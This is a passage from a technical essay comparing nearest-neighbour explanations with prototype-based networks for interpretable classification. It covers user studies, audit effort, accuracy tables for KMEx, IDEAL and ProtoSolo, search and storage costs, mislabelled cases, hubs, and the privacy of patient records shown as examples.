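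ProtoPNet's participants believed 53.6% of the wrong predictions, against 66.8% for people shown kNN neighbours in the 2022 study, but they also believed far fewer of the right ones. Overall, they were worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, with a d′ of 0.53 against 1.35 for kNN. This doesn't establish that neighbours are better, because Kim and colleagues gave people a harder task. They hid the species names to stop people from using prior knowledge, whereas Nguyen and colleagues gave the name, a confidence score and six sample photographs. Davoodi and colleagues also object that *HIVE* left out ProtoPNet's similarity scores and drew rectangles that can misrepresent the matching region. Neurologists preferred Tang and colleagues' neighbours to learned prototypes, but they ranked them only by similarity, so their rankings don't show which would help more in finding errors.

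In a second task, Kim and colleagues showed people explanations for four possible species at once and asked which species was right. On images that the network had classified correctly, people chose the right species 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% of the time with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. This task makes people compare explanations, much as *PCNN*'s display does, and it would work equally well with the nearest examples from four classes.

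Kim and colleagues also asked how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before people preferred it. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses such as identifying birds and 10.9 for high-risk ones such as driving. The kNN readout lost 0.37 points on birds, far less than people said they would give up for explanations. But they gave these answers after a task in which they had believed more than half of the wrong predictions, so they may have valued the explanations because they wrongly thought the explanations helped them catch errors.

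## How many cases the model must store and show

A kNN readout shows ten or twenty training examples with each prediction, but it searches thousands or millions to find them. The examples it shows are a *local explanation*, an account of why the model made that one prediction. A *global explanation* describes how the model behaves overall. Someone approving a model before it is used needs a global explanation, because there are no predictions to look at yet.

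*Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2023) describes prototypes as global explanations that spare people from examining the entire dataset. At ten seconds per case, a person could look through the 15 digit prototypes of Li and colleagues in two and a half minutes and ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes in five and a half hours. The 12,411 recordings in Tang and colleagues' case bank would take 34 hours, and the 1,281,167 training images of ImageNet would take 89 working weeks of 40 hours. Even prototype networks may be too large to audit comfortably, and Moffett and colleagues name the large number of prototypes as one reason these networks are hard to understand.

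An auditor can still learn something about a large bank by sampling it. If 300 randomly chosen cases contain no mislabelled ones, the share of mislabelled cases in the whole bank is below 1% with 95% confidence. The auditor can also count how many cases come from each hospital or age group. But a sample will usually miss a single bad case that may determine someone's prediction.

### What a short list leaves out

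A short list of prototypes is easier to read, but it can miss rare forms of a class. Suppose 1% of the recordings in a class show an unusual waveform. Five prototypes picked at random from that class have a 95% chance of including none of them, and it takes 299 to have a 95% chance of including at least one. A bank of all training examples includes every form that occurs in the training data, but recordings of a rare form may not make up a majority of the neighbours that vote. If only three stored recordings show the form and k is 10, the other seven votes must come from recordings that look different.

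Gautam and colleagues measured coverage on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits labelled for 40 attributes. They trained networks to distinguish men from women, varied the number of prototypes, and counted how many attributes the prototypes captured, using the training image nearest to each prototype. ProtoPNet's prototypes captured at most 32 attributes, however many prototypes there were. When they placed prototypes by clustering instead, the count kept rising with the number of prototypes, even on ProtoPNet's embeddings. So coverage depends on the method of choosing prototypes as well as their number.

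A model can be accurate even when its prototypes cover the data poorly. Davoodi and colleagues found that TesNet reached about 88% accuracy on a small part of ImageNet with only seven prototypes, one per class, but these prototypes bore little resemblance to the image parts they matched.

### Cluster centres as prototypes

Gautam and colleagues' clustering method, KMEx (K-Means Explainer), turns an ordinary trained classifier into a prototype classifier without retraining the encoder:

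1. Compute the embeddings of all training examples.
2. Within each class, use k-means clustering to find L centres.
3. Discard the linear head and predict the class of the nearest centre.

The k in "k-means" is the number of clusters and has nothing to do with the k in kNN. The algorithm assigns each embedding to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of the embeddings assigned to it, and repeats both steps until little changes. In this way it looks for centres p that make the following sum small for class c:

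$$\sum_{i:\,y_i = c}\; \min_{l = 1,\dots,L} \|z_i - p_{c,l}\|^2$$

Most datasets in the comparison had ten classes and five prototypes per class, or 50 prototypes. CelebA had two classes with 20 prototypes each. All figures below are percentages. The last column gives the share of ProtoPNet's prototypes that were "ghosted", Gautam and colleagues' term for prototypes that were not the nearest prototype for any training image.

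| Dataset | ResNet-34's linear head | KMEx | ProtoPNet | ProtoPNet's ghosted prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 61.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.4 | 92.3 | 92.4 | 58.0 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 92.6 | 92.4 | 94.4 | 49.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.6 | 85.3 | 84.9 | 16.5 |
| STL-10 (animals and vehicles) | 91.8 | 91.9 | 88.1 | 22.1 |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 86.5 | 86.6 | 87.8 | 15.6 |
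| CelebA | 98.5 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 69.5 |

KMEx never lost more than 0.3 points compared with the linear head, and none of its prototypes were ghosted. Gautam and colleagues say that ghosted prototypes are never used for prediction, but in ProtoPNet a prototype can affect the score without being nearest to anything, because the linear head adds up the similarities to all prototypes. Still, someone who reads the full list of prototypes would probably overestimate how much the ghosted ones matter.

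With 50 prototypes, one can print the distance from the input to each, so a reader can check that the case shown is the nearest. Dasgupta and colleagues pointed out that nobody can check this by eye in larger sets. On 200 bird species, KMEx needed ten prototypes per class to score 78.4%, against 78.6% for the linear head. That is 2,000 prototypes for a collection of about 6,000 photographs, only about a threefold reduction.

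Minimising the k-means objective can also leave rare cases without a centre of their own. Suppose 99 examples of a class follow a standard normal distribution along a line, one unusual example lies far from them on the same line, and there are two centres to place. Splitting the 99 examples between both centres lowers their sum of squares from about 99 to about 36. Giving the unusual example its own centre lowers the total more only if that example is nearly nine standard deviations from the mean. Five unusual examples at the same point would get their own centre from about 4.5 standard deviations. Embeddings have many more dimensions, but k-means still favours the centres that most reduce the total squared distance, and small groups contribute little to that total.

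Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, tested KMEx again and asked whether a linear head already contains prototypes. The head has one weight vector per class, which could serve as the prototype, and scores an embedding by its dot product with that vector. The average cosine similarity between these vectors and the embeddings of their own class was only about 0.5, compared with 0.79 to 0.93 for KMEx's centres. A weight vector indicates on which side of a boundary its class lies and can be far from any actual example of the class, so the training image nearest to it would illustrate the class poorly.

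The two researchers also extended the method to patches, assigning each patch of an image to its nearest prototype and the image to the class with the most patches. The B4 version uses only the encoder's final patch vectors, while B234 combines the outputs of the last three of the encoder's four blocks, which gives more detailed maps of the image.

| Readout on ResNet-34 | MNIST (%) | STL-10 (%) | Birds (%) |
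|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head | 99.4 | 86.1 | 79.1 |
| KMEx | 99.4 | 85.6 | 78.6 |
| B4 | 99.4 | 85.5 | 75.2 |
| B234 | 98.5 | 77.9 | 52.8 |
| ProtoPNet | 99.4 | 72.7 | 66.4 |

KMEx again lost at most half a point. Boubekki and Clemmensen write that B4 matches the original network, but on birds it is 3.9 points behind. B234 loses far more on birds, so its detailed maps explain a much less accurate classifier. The ProtoPNet row probably understates the method's accuracy, which was about 78% on birds in Chen and colleagues' experiments with other encoders.

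These encoders had all trained on labels for the classes they were tested on, which draws the examples of each class together, so a few centres are enough. In *Visual Recognition with Deep Nearest Centroids*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2022) train the encoder from the start to classify examples by their distance to such centres.

### Accuracy against the number of prototypes

Angelov, Kangin and Zhang (2023), in *Towards interpretable-by-design deep learning algorithms*, studied encoders trained on other data. Their framework, IDEAL, freezes the encoder, selects prototypes from the embeddings of the new training set, and predicts the class of the nearest prototype. They compared random selection, k-means and two clustering methods that process examples one at a time. The table shows how accuracy depended on the number of k-means centres per class, with a ResNet-101 as the encoder:

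| Centres per class | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 89.34 | 68.17 |
| 10 | 89.90 | 68.45 |
| 25 | 90.32 | 69.63 |
| 100 | 90.58 | 69.97 |
| 250 | 91.28 | 70.34 |
| 500 | 91.70 | 68.85 |
| 1,000 | 91.42 | – |

CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so with 500 centres per class every image is its own centre, and the method becomes the nearest-neighbour rule with k = 1 on the full training set. Reducing the 50,000 images to 500 centres in total, five per class, lowered accuracy by only 0.68 points. Using 250 centres per class, half the number of images, gave accuracy 1.49 points higher than using all the images.

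The comparison at 500 centres doesn't show that a short list beats a kNN readout with ten or twenty neighbours, because it didn't include a vote among several neighbours. A centre averages many embeddings, which smooths out their individual peculiarities, and a vote has a similar effect. In another experiment by Angelov and colleagues, on CIFAR-10 with a vision transformer and 5,000 prototypes, the nearest k-means centre gave 95.59% accuracy. Replacing each centre with the real image nearest to it lowered accuracy to 94.04% with one neighbour, but using nine neighbours brought it back up to 95.34%.

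A centre is an average of embeddings, so it has no picture to show as an explanation. KMEx displays the nearest training image instead, but it measures distances to the centre, so the image only approximates the reference point that the model used. Using the training image itself as the reference point removes this discrepancy but lowers accuracy. With a larger vision transformer and one neighbour, the drop ranged from 0.15 points on STL-10 (99.71% to 99.56%) to 4.96 on the EuroSAT satellite images (88.93% to 83.97%), with a drop of 3.43 on CIFAR-100 (82.18% to 78.75%).

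The choice of prototypes matters most when the encoder has not trained on the task. On CIFAR-100, with a frozen vision transformer and 10,000 prototypes, accuracy was 72.39% with random selection and 79.12% with k-means. After the encoder had trained on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 89.90% and 90.48%. Angelov and colleagues conclude that the choice makes no significant difference after such training, but their own results for VGG-16, an older convolutional network, contradict this. With 1,200 prototypes, its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 53.83% with random selection and 73.83% with k-means.

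In *On Error and Compression Rates for Prototype Rules*, Kerem and Weiss (2023) studied OptiNet, a rule that keeps a reduced set of prototypes. They proved that, under certain smoothness and tail conditions on the data, OptiNet can compress the training set substantially while its error stays close to the best achievable rate. Such results concern prediction error, and a set that gives low error may still lack a good match to show for an unusual input.

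### Neighbours by prototype similarity

ProtoKNN, by Ukai, Hirakawa and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks like It Rather than That*, keeps learned prototypes but replaces the linear head with a kNN classifier. As Tang and colleagues point out, it doesn't compare the input with training examples in the way their own network does. It runs kNN on the vector of similarities to the M prototypes:

$$s(x) = \big(\text{sim}(x, p_1), \dots, \text{sim}(x, p_M)\big)$$

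Two inputs are neighbours if they resemble the same prototypes to the same degree. These neighbours can differ from those found by searching the embeddings. For example, if similarity depends on Euclidean distance and the two prototypes are at (0, 0) and (4, 0), then inputs at (2, 3) and (2, −3) have identical similarity vectors even though they are six units apart. Such coincidences become less likely with more prototypes.

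Each coordinate of this vector measures resemblance to something a person can look at, so the coordinates are easier to interpret than those of an embedding. A neighbour could be explained by saying that both birds match the same head and wing prototypes. But the design loses the main advantage of a short list, because the kNN classifier needs the training examples' similarity vectors as well as the prototypes. Ukai and colleagues wanted a similarity-based classifier for tasks where inputs may belong to classes absent from training. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, ProtoKNN is the most accurate prototype network on both birds and cars.

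### One prototype per class score

Peng, He and Chen (2025), in *ProtoSolo*, try to make the local explanation as short as possible. Their network learns ten prototypes per class, but only the best match in each class counts:

$$G_c(x) = \max_{u = 1,\dots,10} \text{sim}(x, p_{c,u})$$

A linear head then combines these maxima. Training pushes the weights that connect one class's maximum to another class's score almost to zero, so a class's score is nearly its best similarity times one weight. A prototype in ProtoSolo is a 7-by-7 map of where a single encoder feature is active, which includes information from the whole image, whereas a prototype in ProtoPNet describes one patch.

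| Model on ResNet-50 | Prototypes per class score | Birds (%) | Cars (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet with one prototype per class | 1 | 72.6 | 87.7 |
| ProtoPNet, only the best of ten counts | 1 | 72.4 | 87.4 |
| ProtoSolo | 1 | 74.9 | 89.5 |
| ProtoPNet | 10 | 79.2 | 86.1 |
| ProtoPNet without projection | 10 | 79.8 | 89.9 |
| ProtoArgNet | 49 | 85.4 | 89.3 |

Peng and colleagues' claim that ProtoSolo matches the best interpretable methods is roughly true for cars, although ProtoPNet without the projection step does slightly better there. On birds, ProtoSolo is 10.5 points behind ProtoArgNet, a prototype network that needs 49 prototypes to explain a class. In the first two rows, learning ten prototypes and using only the best one was no more accurate than learning one.

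One prototype explains the score of one class, but the prediction depends on that score being higher than 199 others on the bird dataset. Calling this a single-prototype decision therefore slightly understates what a reader needs to see. To understand why the model chose one species over another, they need at least the runner-up's prototype too. The model also stores 2,000 prototypes, so its global explanation is as long as ProtoPNet's.

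### Storage and search

The embeddings of the full ImageNet training set, with 1,024 numbers of four bytes each, take up:

$$1{,}281{,}167 \times 1{,}024 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 5.2 \text{ GB}$$

A linear head for 1,000 classes needs 1,000 × 1,024 × 4 bytes, or about 4 MB, and KMEx with five centres per class would need about 20 MB. The bank is about 1,281 times the size of the linear head, because it stores one vector per training image instead of one per class, and each class has about 1,281 training images on average. Showing the neighbours also requires storing the images, which at 100 KB each would take up another 128 GB, far more than the embeddings.

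An exact search needs about 1.3 billion multiply-adds per query, compared with one million for the linear head. This is still far fewer than the tens of billions a large vision transformer needs to compute the query's embedding. Memory is usually the bigger burden, because the search has to read all 5.2 GB, although many queries can share one pass. For smaller banks, neither arithmetic nor memory matters much. For example, Tang and colleagues' search of 12,411 recordings added about four seconds for the entire test set.

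*Approximate search* saves time or memory but sometimes misses a true neighbour. One common method divides the bank into cells by k-means clustering and searches only the few cells with centres nearest the query. Another compresses the embeddings, for example by splitting each one's 1,024 numbers into 64 blocks and replacing each block with a one-byte code for the most similar entry in a table of 256 typical blocks. This shrinks an embedding from 4,096 bytes to 64 and the ImageNet bank to about 82 MB, plus the tables. *Billion-scale similarity search with GPUs* (Johnson, Douze and Jégou, 2019) combines such techniques, and Gautam and colleagues recommend it for clustering very large datasets.

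Approximate search can change which neighbours the model shows. Suppose two cells on a line have their centres at 0 and 10, so the border between them is at 5. A query at 4.8 falls into the first cell. If the search covers only that cell, it may return a case at 3.0 and miss a much closer one at 5.1. Searching more cells makes such misses rarer but takes longer.

The usual measure of search quality is recall, the share of true neighbours that the search finds. With a recall of 95% and k = 10, the search misses an average of one neighbour every two queries. If misses were independent, only about 60% of queries would get all ten true neighbours. The predicted class would change much less often than the set of neighbours, because a missed neighbour's replacement usually has the same label.

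The explanation can remain faithful even then, because the cases that the search returned are the ones that voted, and their labels still determine the prediction exactly. But they are no longer the ten most similar cases in the bank, and the display shouldn't claim that they are. The display should also use the results of the search used for the prediction, because a second search with different settings might return other cases. Whoever maintains the system should save the search index, since rebuilding it from a different random start can change which neighbours are found for the same input.

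### Adding and removing cases

A kNN readout has no weights to train, so one can add a case by storing its embedding and label. To test whether IDEAL can be extended similarly, Angelov and colleagues introduced the CIFAR-100 classes ten at a time. With the larger vision transformer, accuracy after the last step was 82.20%, practically the same as the 82.18% with all classes available from the start. A network that keeps training on new classes tends to lose accuracy on the old ones (catastrophic forgetting), which a frozen encoder with stored prototypes avoids by design.

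Angelov and colleagues also report a large lead over the best earlier method, which scored 65.86%. Most of this lead probably comes from the encoder, because IDEAL with a ResNet-50 scored only 64.18%. IDEAL also used 10,000 prototypes, while the earlier method stored 1,000 examples.

One new case has a limited effect. Suppose a bank contains no examples of a certain type of discharge, and the ten neighbours of such a recording all have the label 0. Adding one similar recording with the label 1 raises the prediction to 0.1, and it takes five to reach the threshold of 0.5. With cluster centres, a single case has even less influence. If a cluster has n cases and centre p, adding a case with embedding z to it moves the centre by:

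$$\frac{z - p}{n + 1}$$

On MNIST, 50 centres represent 60,000 training images, an average of 1,200 each. Adding one more image would move a centre by less than a thousandth of the distance between that image and the centre.

Deleting a case is as easy as adding one, but an encoder trained on that case will still be influenced by it. Any retraining of the encoder makes the stored embeddings obsolete and requires recomputing the whole bank.

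### Mislabelled cases

A mislabelled case votes like any other. Suppose a given share of labels in a two-class bank is wrong, the errors are independent, and all the neighbours of an input truly belong to its class. The probability that wrong labels win the vote is then:

| Share of wrong labels | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.12% | 0.0006% |
| 20% | 20% | 5.8% | 1.2% |

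Voting therefore protects well against scattered labelling errors but much less against systematic ones. If one hospital always mislabelled a certain harmless wave as a discharge, all ten neighbours of such a wave could be wrong. Clustering has the same weakness. Scattered errors usually have little effect on the centres, but if the bank contains a compact group of ravens labelled as crows, k-means may well place a "crow" centre among them.

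Wrong labels also affect a linear head, which learns from them during training, but a kNN readout shows them to users. A physician who sees an obviously harmless recording with eight votes for a discharge can report it, and correcting the label takes effect at the next prediction. One can also look for suspicious labels in advance by listing the stored cases whose labels disagree with most of their neighbours' labels. Someone should check the list by hand, because it will also contain correctly labelled examples of rare forms, which a large bank is supposed to preserve.

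### Hubs

Some cases may appear among the neighbours of very many inputs. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović studied such cases, called hubs, in *Hubs in Space* (2010). For a stored case i, one counts the inputs x that have it among their k neighbours:

$$h_i = \sum_x \mathbf{1}[i \in N_k(x)]$$

If there are as many inputs as stored cases, a stored case is on average among the k nearest neighbours of exactly k inputs, but in many dimensions these counts can be very uneven. For example, suppose the embeddings of 10,000 stored cases have 1,000 independent coordinates, each normally distributed with a variance of 1. The squared distance of a case from the centre of the data is then 1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 45. A case whose squared distance is two standard deviations below average is also somewhat closer to a typical input. With a normal approximation, it would be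 among the ten nearest neighbours of about 65 in 10,000 inputs, while a case at the average distance would be among the ten nearest neighbours of fewer than one input.

The advantage is small compared with the distances, but in 1,000 dimensions all the distances are so similar that it determines which cases are among the ten nearest. Real embeddings vary in far fewer directions, so the effect should be weaker. Cosine similarity removes differences in length, but cases near the average direction can still be similar to everything. Subtracting the mean embedding before computing the cosine should help.

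A mislabelled hub does much more harm than other mislabelled cases because it votes on so many predictions. Hubs also make explanations less informative, since a recording that appears as a neighbour for many patients reveals little about any one of them. Many other stored cases may almost never appear as neighbours, so a bank of 12,411 recordings can offer less variety than its size suggests. Computing $h_i$ for the whole bank takes one search per stored case, and reviewing the labels of the cases with the highest counts is a good use of an expert's time.

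### Patients on display

When the cases are medical records, each explanation shows one patient's data to someone who is dealing with another patient. One second of brain activity without a name probably identifies nobody, but a photograph of a face, or a table row with an age, a postcode and a rare diagnosis, could still identify the patient after the name is removed.

A prototype network like ProtoPNet limits the exposure, because only the training images behind its prototypes appear. The 2023 network for brain recordings had 108 prototypes, so a hospital would have needed permission from at most 108 patients to show them. With a kNN readout, any of the 12,411 recordings may appear. Someone with unlimited queries could collect the whole bank ten recordings at a time, which would take at least 1,242 queries and probably many more, because some cases rarely come up. Hubs would also make the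 exposure unfair, because a few patients' records would appear far more often than everyone else's.

Storing only the recordings' embeddings and labels would keep the predictions the same, but it would remove the explanation and might not protect the patients. The decoder of Li and colleagues rebuilds an image from its embedding, so being unreadable to people doesn't make an embedding anonymous. Cluster centres are safer when they average many patients, but KMEx displays the real training image nearest to each centre, which belongs to one person.

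A hospital could instead build the bank only from patients who have agreed to have their records shown. If a patient later withdraws, deleting the case immediately stops it from appearing. The bank would be smaller, however, and if people with rare conditions are easier to identify and therefore less willing to agree, unusual cases will be the most likely to be missing.
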